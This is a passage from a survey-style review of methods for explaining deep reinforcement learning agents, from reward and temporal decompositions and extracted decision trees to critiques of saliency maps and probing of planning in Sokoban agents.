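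For example, suppose C multiplies two predictions, which are 3 and 2 for the chosen action and 1 and 1 for the alternative. The Q-values are 6 and 1, a gap of 5. C's sensitivity to the first prediction equals the second prediction, which averages 1.5 along the line. The first prediction changes by 2, so it contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. C's sensitivity to the second prediction equals the first, which averages 2. The second prediction changes by 1, so it contributes 2 × 1 = 2. The two contributions add up to the gap of 5.

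They would add up for any smooth C and any weights. Lin and colleagues approximate the average with 30 steps along the line, which introduces a small numerical error. The explanation is therefore faithful to the agent in the sense that it accounts for the whole action gap using intermediate values from the agent's own computation.

### Performance and flaws in a strategy game

Lin and colleagues tested the model on cartpole, Lunar Lander and Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along two lanes and attack the enemy's bases. A player may have thousands of purchases to choose from, and the only reward comes at the end of the game. Both features make the game far harder than any problem on which researchers tested belief maps.

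One agent had 17 features. Twelve predicted the damage each of three kinds of soldier would do to each of four bases, and five described how the game would end. A second agent had 131 features, which added details such as the players' income and the damage each kind of soldier would do to the others.

Lin and colleagues trained every agent ten times with different random seeds. In cartpole and Lunar Lander, the self-predicting agents performed as well as ordinary DQN agents. In Tug of War they did as well or better, and the agent with 17 features came to win nearly every game against its training opponent. Learning to make meaningful predictions helped in this game, since an agent with the same architecture but no training on the 17 features never learned to play. Lin and colleagues suspect that passing all its information through only 17 numbers restricted this agent too much.

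Lin and colleagues checked the predictions by pausing training at intervals, simulating the current policy many times from a set of test states, and comparing the results with the network's output. The mean squared error was small by the end of training in every game. In cartpole it first rose sharply, because a bad policy drops the pole almost at once, which is easy to predict, and prediction becomes harder as the agent improves. They show the errors only as curves, so it is difficult to judge whether the errors are small compared with the action gaps.

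The explanations exposed flaws in agents that otherwise played well. In one cartpole state, the cart was near the right edge and the agent pushed it left, mainly because of the edge. When Lin and colleagues mirrored the state, the agent pushed left again, toward the nearby edge. The explanation attributed this push to the pole's angle, which suggested that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

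In Tug of War, an agent lost to an opponent it had not met in training. It had 1,500 minerals, the game's currency, and could have defended its bottom base, but it bought only one building there and the base fell. The explanation showed that the agent predicted a better defence from a larger purchase, but that a higher prediction of damage to the enemy in the top lane outweighed it. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and suggested training it against more varied opponents.

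The agent's prediction about the top lane was a poor guide to the game, but it caused the purchase. The explanation was useful here because it faithfully showed that prediction.

### When the rewards will arrive

Towers and colleagues split the Q-value by time step. Their *temporal reward decomposition* gives the network N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last is the expected sum of all later discounted rewards. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so correct outputs add up to the correct Q-value. The agent chooses actions using the sum of its outputs, so here too the parts always add up to the number that determines its choice.

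For the drone choosing between the chest and the coins, the Q-value of 3.26 for up becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26), and the Q-value of 3.52 for down becomes (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81).

The network learns by shifting its own predictions. After the drone's first move down, the next coin is one move away, and the predictions from there are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. The target for the earlier state is the reward just received, 0, followed by these predictions, each multiplied by the discount factor of 0.95. Towers and colleagues first tried training only the sum of the outputs, as in ordinary Q-learning, but the individual outputs did not converge to the right rewards.

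They then applied the method to Atari games, starting from published DQN agents and using each as a teacher. The new agent learned from a million stored moves and then from four million steps of its own play, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's choices. In one training run with 25 predicted rewards, it scored 399 in Breakout, compared with the teacher's 386.9. It scored 1,444 to the teacher's 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 to 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. A single run cannot show that the new agents are better, but the learning curves from three runs of each setting also approached the teachers' scores, and predicting more rewards did not lower the new agents' scores. Training ran about 10 per cent slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because the teacher had to run as well.

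Towers and colleagues based their explanations on agents that predict 40 future rewards. In Space Invaders, the predictions peaked every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot. Near peaks were sharp, while distant ones spread over several steps. Rewards in these games are capped at 1, so Towers and colleagues read each peak as the agent's confidence that it will score at that moment. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they compared firing with waiting. The predicted reward peaked earlier for firing than for waiting, and the two predictions were nearly the same after both peaks, so waiting would only delay the reward.

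The method can handle pixel input because its explanation has 41 numbers however many screens the game can show. Towers and colleagues contrast this with belief maps and other decompositions by state, which nobody had shown to work in complex environments. But the 40 steps cover only part of the Q-value. The discount factor is 0.99, so if rewards arrived at a steady rate forever, two-thirds of the Q-value would be in the last output, which doesn't show when rewards arrive. Towers and colleagues compared the agents' total Q-values with their teachers' but did not report whether the individual rewards arrived when predicted.

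Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, measured exactly this kind of accuracy, though only in a table. Their method predicts any outcome o at a given number of steps h after an action:

O_h(s, a) = E[o(s_h, a_h, s_h₊₁)], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

If the outcome is an event, O_h is the probability that it happens at that step. For the robot moving up from its start, the probability of reaching the charger is 1 on the fourth move and 0 on every other move. Multiplying each O_h by γʰ and adding the results gives the general value function for o.

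The method learns totals over one step, two steps and so on, and then subtracts each total from the next. If the expected number of deliveries is 0.2 within nine moves and 0.7 within ten, the chance of a delivery on the tenth move is 0.5. Each total bootstraps only from the total for one step fewer, never from itself. The proof of convergence works by induction on the number of steps, because the one-step total is an average of observed outcomes, and once the estimates for a shorter horizon settle, the next ones can too. Other researchers had proposed this kind of learning as a remedy for the deadly triad, so there is some reason to hope it would be more stable than Q-learning in a network, but Ruggeri and colleagues did not test it in a network.

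The only environment was a version of Taxi with a fuel tank and traffic, in which one movement in ten fails. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was predicted to deliver its passenger most likely after nine or ten steps. With 9 units, it was predicted to refuel first and deliver after 23 or more. The policy had learned a fuel threshold that a person could hardly have guessed from its next move.

The predictions were compared with exact probabilities over a horizon of 30 steps. Their mean squared errors ranged from about 0.000004 to 0.0006, and the highest corresponds to a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. The largest single errors ranged from 12 to 28 percentage points for actions that the policy chose, and from 21 to 78 for actions that it rejected. A contrastive explanation needs predictions for both kinds of action, so even a tabular method with a convergence proof can give a badly wrong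 answer about actions that the policy rejected.

### The price of each method

Each method asks something extra of the designer or changes the agent.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What happens to the agent | Hardest test with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief maps | A finite list of states | It stays the same, and a second network trains beside it | Taxi, with 500 states |
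| Reward decomposition | Named reward types | It has a new architecture and trains from the start | Lunar Lander |
| Embedded self-predictions | Features chosen by hand | It has a new architecture and trains from the start | Tug of War, with up to 131 features |
| Temporal reward decomposition | The number of steps to predict | A retrained agent takes its place | Atari games |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Outcomes and a time limit | It stays the same, and the explainer trains afterwards | None |

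Lin and colleagues defend hand-chosen features, arguing that without them an explanation has to be given in terms of raw inputs, as in a saliency map, and a person must guess what the highlighted pixels mean. They add that in many applications the features already exist or experts can supply them with reasonable effort. This is convincing for a game with bases and soldiers, but less so when nobody knows in advance what the agent has learned to respond to, because the explanation can only include features on the list.

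Networks can also learn the features. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a method from 2016 that compresses each state into a short list of numbers from which another network can rebuild the state and its reward. The agent then predicts future totals of these numbers. This makes the successor representation practical in large problems and saves the designer from choosing features by hand, but the numbers have no names, so the predictions no longer give the reader an explanation.

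Retraining is a more serious problem when the agent to be explained is already in use. The Atari agents imitate their teachers closely but are different agents, so an explanation of what a new agent predicts may not apply to its teacher. Temporal policy decomposition avoids this by learning from a finished policy, although in the Taxi experiment the explainer needed five million training steps, compared with 500,000 for the policy itself. It also predicts what the policy will do, rather than the future behavior on which the agent's Q-values are based, so its explanations are not tied to the agent's own computation.

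Some recent work explains agents by simulating the future. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to answer questions about an agent. It splits Q-values by reward type and by time, using simulation to avoid retraining the agent. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) build a tree of possible futures by repeatedly sampling actions from a deep policy and simulating the results, which they demonstrated on traffic lights. They prove that with enough samples, the most frequent action at each point is the policy's most probable action. The proof concerns only sampling, so it applies to neural networks as well as tables. It does not guarantee that the simulated future is typical, because the method simulates each sampled action once, even if its outcome is random.

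Decomposition may take almost no extra work for designers building a new agent. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) splits a robot's value network into one head for completing the task and one for grasping, on top of shared layers. The split is meant to speed up learning rather than to explain the agent, but an agent built this way already computes the parts that a reward-difference explanation would need.

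It is less clear whether any of these predictions help people. Lin and colleagues left user studies to future work. Juozapaitis and colleagues aimed their first explanations at experts and had not yet finished a study of non-experts. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of learned prediction. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict how the environment responds to actions, then uses it to show how the situation would have to differ for the agent to do what the user expected. In a test with a virtual household agent, these examples helped non-experts understand why the agent had failed and what would need to change.

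## The case that results from small environments mislead

Most of the deep agents that have been successfully explained so far play games with simple rules, and researchers chose in advance what the explanations would describe. Sceptics doubt that we can learn much about harder problems from these results. They argue that small problems differ from large ones in more than size, and they can point to several methods that looked convincing until somebody tested them more widely. But some of those methods would have failed on the nine-square grid too, so whether a failure supports the sceptics depends on its cause.

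### Easier in kind

Stephen Casper makes the argument most fully in a series of posts called the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence". The series mainly criticizes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper divides this work into two steps, proposing a program that the network might be running and testing whether the network runs it. Casper thinks the testing may be manageable, but that proposing the program is much harder because it resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification or a set of examples. Current program synthesis methods fail on large problems.

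On a toy problem, a person can write the program just by looking at the grid. "Go up to the top row, then right" fully describes a good policy for the robot. Casper argues that nobody should use deep learning on a problem with such an easy solution. Networks are useful where people can't write the program, and in those cases a researcher can't guess the answer. Success on a toy problem therefore doesn't test the hardest step, which is finding an answer that the researcher couldn't have guessed.

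This argument applies less directly to explanations of agents, because researchers can train a network to predict an agent's future rewards without guessing the agent's algorithm. But people still have to choose what to predict and interpret the result, and both are easier in a familiar problem. Readers could recognize the outward and return journeys in the Taxi maps because they already knew what a taxi should do. Lin and colleagues could list useful features for Tug of War because they had built the game.

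One commenter on Casper's post objected that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that help with real ones, and that understanding small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper accepted the history but replied that toy work should eventually produce tools that compete with what engineers already use, and saw no clear trend toward this after six years of research on small circuits inside networks. This standard reflects what Casper wants from the field. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper agreed that interpretability is basically about finding and fixing bugs in models. Someone who mainly wants to understand how networks learn could reasonably wait longer for a useful tool.

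Neel Nanda, who also works on mechanistic interpretability, thinks that people drawn to theory often form elegant hypotheses about toy models and never check them in the language models they care about. His complaint doesn't depend on program synthesis. Nobody seems to have run such a check for belief maps. Towers and colleagues noted in 2024 that the same was true of a method by Tsuchiya and co-authors that measures the importance of each future state. The lack of published checks isn't evidence that the methods fail, but belief maps were four years old by then, and researchers seldom publish attempts that don't work.

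### Saliency maps under intervention

The sceptics' best-documented example is the saliency map, an image highlighted in places meant to show where an agent is focusing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about deep agents that rested on such maps. Forty of the claims went beyond the agent's focus and tried to explain its behavior. Researchers had backed only three of the 46 with any further experiment. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

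Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents trained with A2C, a method that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They ran the agents in ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game state.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a good player can open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. The agent hadn't learned a general rule about tunnels, even though the saliency map's highlight around the tunnel suggested that it had learned to aim there. With a general rule, the highlight should have moved with the wall when the researchers shifted all the bricks sideways. But its strength depended on where the tunnel was, fading when they moved the bricks left and growing when they moved them right. The highlight also changed when they mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together.

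In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed, and counting it down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the alteration. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same course every time. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one value was statistically significant. The saliency maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how.

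Enemies seemed more salient when they were close, so the third hypothesis was that the Amidar agent had learned to notice nearby enemies. But the apparent pattern wasn't there when the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away; saliency had almost no correlation with distance (−0.06 to 0.04).

The size of the games doesn't cause these failures. A saliency map shows how much the network's output changes when a program blurs or masks some pixels, but the explanations were about tunnels and enemies. The same mistake is possible on the nine-square grid. Suppose the robot's network receives both its position and the number of moves it has made. If the robot always starts in the same corner and follows the same route, the move count gives its position exactly, and the network may learn to rely on the count alone. A saliency map would highlight the count, and an observer might conclude that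 the robot was hurrying. Atrey and colleagues suspected something similar in Amidar, where the game is deterministic and an agent could use the score to look up its next move. The robot's observer can discover the mistake within minutes by starting the robot in all eight squares. An Atari game has too many states to try them all, which makes the error harder to find.

Defenders of saliency maps can fairly call this misuse. Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend the maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervention. They tested two games and one type of agent, and picked the hypotheses by watching for popular or unusual behavior. All three hypotheses failed, but we can't infer from this how often such readings are wrong in general.

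### Tracing decisions to training data

Some reinforcement learning agents learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, or *trajectories*. In 2023 Shripad Deshmukh and co-authors proposed explaining such an agent's decision by identifying the trajectories responsible for it. Their method converts each trajectory into a list of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters. It then removes one cluster at a time and trains a new agent on the rest. If the new agent chooses a different action in some state, the missing cluster is a candidate explanation for the original agent's choice.

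The original experiments covered a seven-by-seven gridworld, the submarine game Seaquest, and HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-dimensional robot learns to run. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce them and added two Atari games, Breakout and Q\*bert. They reached a verdict on four claims:

| Claim | Gridworld | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q\*bert |
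|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state | Supported | Supported | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |
| Each cluster shows a recognizable behavior | Supported | Not supported | Not supported | Undecided | Undecided |
| Trajectories far from a state can affect the decision there | Supported | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
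| People can identify the responsible trajectories | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The results in the gridworld column do not seem to hold outside a small problem. In one gridworld state, the original agent moved right. A new agent trained without the responsible cluster of trajectories valued all four moves equally, so those trajectories had clearly led the original agent to move right. The cluster that explained half of the gridworld decisions was also the one whose removal lowered the starting value most, from 0.307 to 0.287. In Seaquest, one cluster explained 60 per cent of decisions, but removing another, which explained none, lowered the value most, from 3.57 to 2.01.

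However, the reproduction can't show whether the larger experiments failed because of their size. Deshmukh and co-authors supplied code only for the gridworld, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote the rest from scratch without knowing the original settings. They also had too little computing power to train for as long as they wanted, and their version of Seaquest had more actions. These differences may have caused the failures, although a result that others can't reproduce is also weak evidence for the method.

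The size of the environment more plausibly explains why the clusters are hard to name. In the gridworld, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found clusters in which more than 90 per cent of the trajectories did the same thing, such as falling into lava. In Seaquest they could confirm only one of three behaviors, refilling the submarine's oxygen. HalfCheetah's observations were too complex for them to judge the clusters at all. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviors, so they attribute decisions to shorter segments and try to find segments that each correspond to one behavior. Shortening the trajectories alone may not be enough, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues had already cut 717 Seaquest trajectories into about 24,000 pieces. *Know your Trajectory* (2025)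 also describes the clusters as potentially hard to interpret.

The claim about people was never well supported, even in the gridworld. The original study had 10 participants and the reproduction had 20. Participants saw four trajectories, two of them from the responsible cluster, and chose the one that best explained the agent's action. About 72.5 per cent chose correctly, but half would have been expected to do so by guessing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered the sample too small to support the claim.

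### Trees that grow with the task

Another way to explain a deep policy is to train a simpler model to imitate it. The most common choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends at an action, called a leaf. Saulières counts 17 papers that extract a tree from an agent. The robot's tree needs only one question, whether the robot is in the top row. If it is, it moves right, and otherwise it moves up. This two-leaf tree gives the robot a shortest route to the charger from every square.

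*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known extraction method, which builds on an older imitation method called DAGGER. The current decision tree plays the game, and the network labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would take. VIPER adds these labels to its data, trains a new tree and repeats. It also samples each state in proportion to the difference between the state's best and worst Q-values, so the tree sees more of the states where a mistake could lose a lot of reward.

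VIPER's trees played perfectly in cartpole, the Atari game Pong and a simplified Pong. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's. Bastani and colleagues could also check the trees mathematically. They found a case in which the tree would lose the simplified game, and fixed it by making the paddle slightly longer. But the Atari agent received object positions as numbers, so this success didn't involve learning from pixels.

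Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the imitator can perform than the network. The proof requires a type of training that doesn't exist for decision trees, so VIPER uses a substitute without the guarantee, and the bound doesn't apply to its trees even in the smallest game. The checks of a finished tree don't depend on this bound. They hold if a developer puts the tree in control, but they prove nothing about the network if the tree is only used to explain it.

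In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) show how extracted trees perform as tasks become harder. They allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves and compared its average reward with that of the network it imitated. In the last two tasks in the table, a simulated body with several joints has to run or walk.

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
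|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few for the last two. They could prune the cartpole tree to six leaves, few enough for anyone to read, without losing performance. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90 per cent of the network's reward, and one with 32 leaves earned 78 per cent.

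Trees also grow, and become harder to read, when the agent has more inputs. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent has 50 input features. A tree with at most 15 questions per decision contains about 1,800 different questions, and a tree with at most 20 per decision contains about 4,200. A person could still trace one decision through such a tree. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through a deep tree's computations, so they can't use it to understand the policy as a whole.

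Part of the problem is how researchers extract the trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't perform as well as trees of their size can, and *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) explains that a small tree uses its limited capacity badly when it imitates a complex policy. For example, suppose the robot's network moves it up from the start and from the centre, but right from the two squares next to the start. All of these moves lie on shortest routes. A tree that tests only the robot's row or column needs six leaves to copy the network in every square, although the tree with two leaves reaches the charger just as quickly. VIPER would push the tree toward six leaves because it counts any departure from the network's action as an error, even a harmless one.

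Searching directly for a good small tree avoids this waste, but *SPOT* (2025) still calls scaling such searches a key open challenge. A rule can also test a weighted combination of inputs, such as speed and angle together. *ORCAID* (2026) uses rules of this kind and reports smaller models that stay close to the original policies in continuous control. But each rule is harder to read, so a smaller model isn't necessarily clearer. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of simple policy and found that none gave the best trade-off between readability and performance across tasks.

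The robot's two-leaf tree also disagrees with the network in two of the eight squares while performing equally well. So a tree can perform well without explaining the network accurately, whatever the size of the task. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports larger differences in Atari games. In RoadRunner, a tree scored higher than a DQN agent but chose the same action only 54.7 per cent of the time. In Ms. Pac-Man, a simple statistical model agreed with another agent 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly, presumably because they disagreed at important moments.

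Even perfect agreement can be uninformative. *ReShap* (2026) reports that recordings of its A2C agents in these two games contained fewer than two distinct actions. A model that always output the same action would match such a recording perfectly but explain nothing about how the agent responds to the game.

### Stand-ins that fail on new data

Researchers usually measure how often an imitator agrees with the original model in situations similar to those the imitator learned from. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that this can hide large differences between the two. They built simplified versions of transformers, the type of network behind large language models, by compressing part of the networks' internal computation.

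Friedman and colleagues first tested a two-layer network on closing brackets in the right order, using sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. In each layer, a component called an attention head compares lists of numbers to determine how much each earlier bracket influences the next prediction. The researchers compressed these lists in the second layer to as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the compressed network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed network often made different predictions, so anyone relying on it would have expected the original to fail in cases where it succeeded.

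Friedman and colleagues found the opposite error with another simplification, which made the attention head use only the earlier bracket with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements, but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time. A simplification that matches the original on one kind of new data may therefore not match it on another.

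Similar gaps appeared in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified networks' predictions matched the originals' less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Compressing one attention head reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. However, there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

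Friedman and colleagues suggest that the compression keeps the strongest patterns in its sample of training data and loses weaker ones that matter only in new situations. In the bracket task, the compressed network kept track of whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions. Fitting the compression to more varied data might help, though it could still miss weak but important features.

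The network in the bracket task was tiny, so its size didn't cause the mismatch. Sceptics can't treat this result as proof about large networks either, since that would mean generalizing from small to large, which they criticize others for doing. Friedman and colleagues say others should test whether their findings hold in larger models. The risk applies to extracted trees, which also learn from a limited sample of situations. In a large environment, that sample covers a smaller share of what the agent might encounter.

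### What a known answer makes possible

*The Pea the Mouse and the LLM* defends toy problems by comparing them to the peas and mice that biologists study. In a toy problem, researchers know what the network is supposed to compute and can sometimes trace everything it has learned. The sceptics' evidence supports this defence. Friedman and colleagues knew their test sequences were new because they had generated the language themselves. Atrey and colleagues needed a game they could edit. Researchers could see the Taxi agent's error about driving east only because the correct value follows from simple arithmetic.

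Small environments are better at exposing bad explanation methods than at confirming good ones. If a method gives wrong explanations on a grid where someone can check every answer, there is little reason to trust it in a game where nobody can. But success on the grid doesn't show that the method will work on larger problems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* takes a similar position, arguing that deep theories eventually transform science and engineering but that researchers should also analyze problems that matter.

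A useful method can also look worthless on a toy problem. The reward in the nine-square grid has no components for reward decomposition to separate, but in Lunar Lander the method showed that the agent relied on shaping rewards.

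## The case for reading deep agents from their activations

A neural network computes its output in stages, and researchers can record the activations at each stage. The tabular robot on the nine squares just looks up its values and moves, with no intermediate steps to study. On this view, the network's activations are the best place to look for an explanation of a deep agent, rather than its Q-values or an extra network that predicts the agent's future.

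### What the theorem leaves open

Yau and colleagues' value-ambiguity theorem doesn't rule out explaining a deep agent from its activations, because the proof concerns only Q-values. A network calculates its Q-values from its activations, and this calculation can discard information the activations contain.

Suppose the last hidden layer of the robot's network has two units. One is active when the robot is going to follow the left edge, the other when it is going to follow the bottom edge, and the Q-value is their sum. Activations of (7.29, 0) and (0, 7.29) both give a Q-value of 7.29, so the Q-value alone doesn't show which route the robot will take, but the activations do.

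A network may not contain such units, however. It might recognize the current square and choose a good move without computing anything about later squares, in which case its activations would contain no expected route. Researchers have to check each agent separately, and much of the detailed work has used agents that play Sokoban.

### Probing every square of a puzzle

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves 97.3 per cent of new levels. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting what its actions will do. But it solves more of the difficult levels if researchers make it stand still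 for a few steps first, as if it were using the time to plan.

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and co-authors introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory that stores 32 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares. The network updates all three layers three times before every move, and each round of updates is called a *tick*.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan by keeping track of two things about each square:

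- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will come next time
- whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next push will go

For each square, a probe chooses one of five answers: up, down, left, right or never. A belief map also describes the future square by square, but it learns from its own predictions. Bush and colleagues instead ran the trained agent and used what it did as the correct answers, so a probe's score measures how accurately it predicts the future.

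Bush and colleagues' smallest probe computes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers at one position for each of the five answers, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A probe this simple can't solve the puzzle by itself. A larger one uses a three-by-three patch of positions and has 1,440 weights. For comparison, the researchers also trained baseline probes on the raw input, which describes the contents of each square.

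The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the five answers, for whichever of the three layers scored highest.

| What the probe reads | Agent's next step onto a square | Next push off a square |
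|---|---|---|
| One position in the network | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of raw input | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3×3 patch of the network | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A 3×3 patch of raw input | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Reading a larger patch of the network adds little, so most of the information about a square is at that square's own position. The single-square baseline is easy to beat, though, because the contents of one square reveal little about the agent's route, while a position in the network has already received information from the rest of the board. Beating this baseline shows that the network computes something about each square's future, but not that the agent uses it.

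The same method can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as left, left, up. They trained probes to read a whole layer and predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the smallest probes but did only slightly better than their baselines. The agent seems to store directions on squares rather than a sequence of moves.

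### Plans that change, and changing them

When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the network had 15 extra ticks before its first move. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks, as they should if the agent is improving a plan. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions extended forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, as in *bidirectional search*, often along several paths at once.

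In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that avoided the problem. Bush and colleagues picked such examples by eye from levels they had designed, so the examples don't show how often the agent corrects itself. In a more systematic comparison across training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage as the probes began to work well.

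The strongest evidence comes from changing the plan. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding this list to the 32 numbers at a position should push the network toward that answer:

new g(x, y) = g(x, y) + w

Here g(x, y) is the activations at the square's position and w is the probe's weights for the chosen answer.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested it on 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

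| Layer changed | Agent rerouted | Agent, random weights | Box rerouted | Box, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights often succeeded too, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to stop the agent from taking the short route. The probes' weights still did much better, which is good evidence that the agent uses this information to choose its moves. But accuracy and influence don't match exactly, since the small probes predicted pushes best from the second layer, while steering a box worked best in the third.

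### Reading the plan without a probe

A probe can use any activation that correlates with the agent's future moves, even one the network doesn't use to choose them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by directly inspecting the *channels* of another Sokoban agent with the same design. Each layer has 32 numbers at every board position, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels.

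They found 20 channels that track future pushes, 10 that track the agent's own future moves, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the *path channels*. In a channel for pushing right, a high activation on a square means a box there will go right. Of the other 37 channels, some mark objects or the agent's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute what it could from a recent observation. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

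Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to change the agent's actions by editing its activations, and compared the path channels with probes. Editing the push channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a push probe. For the agent's own moves, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They conclude that some of the activations probes find predict the plan without causing it. Their results support this strongly for the agent's own moves but only weakly for pushes, where the gap is small. The low figure for probes on the agent's own moves doesn't contradict Bush and colleagues' success at rerouting the agent, because Bush and colleagues repeated their changes over many steps in specially built levels.

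Because each path channel has a clear meaning, the weights between channels show how the network builds a plan. Some weights mark the squares next to boxes and targets. Others, the *plan extension kernels*, extend a path by one square at each update, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing it if it leads to a dead end. If two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

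Taufeeque and colleagues tested the account of dead ends by making the negative activations positive. In one level, the network then planned a path through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the network from erasing a path in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9 per cent in the channels for roughly the next ten steps. The researchers suggest that negative activations in the short-term channels also have other causes.

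An account of this kind can explain why an agent takes a route, whereas a forecast would only show which route it takes. The agent favours whichever path connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shorter one. A developer might instead assume that it compares the lengths of routes, because it loses a little reward at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished paths, each two squares short of the target, it chose a path of 13 squares over one of 7.

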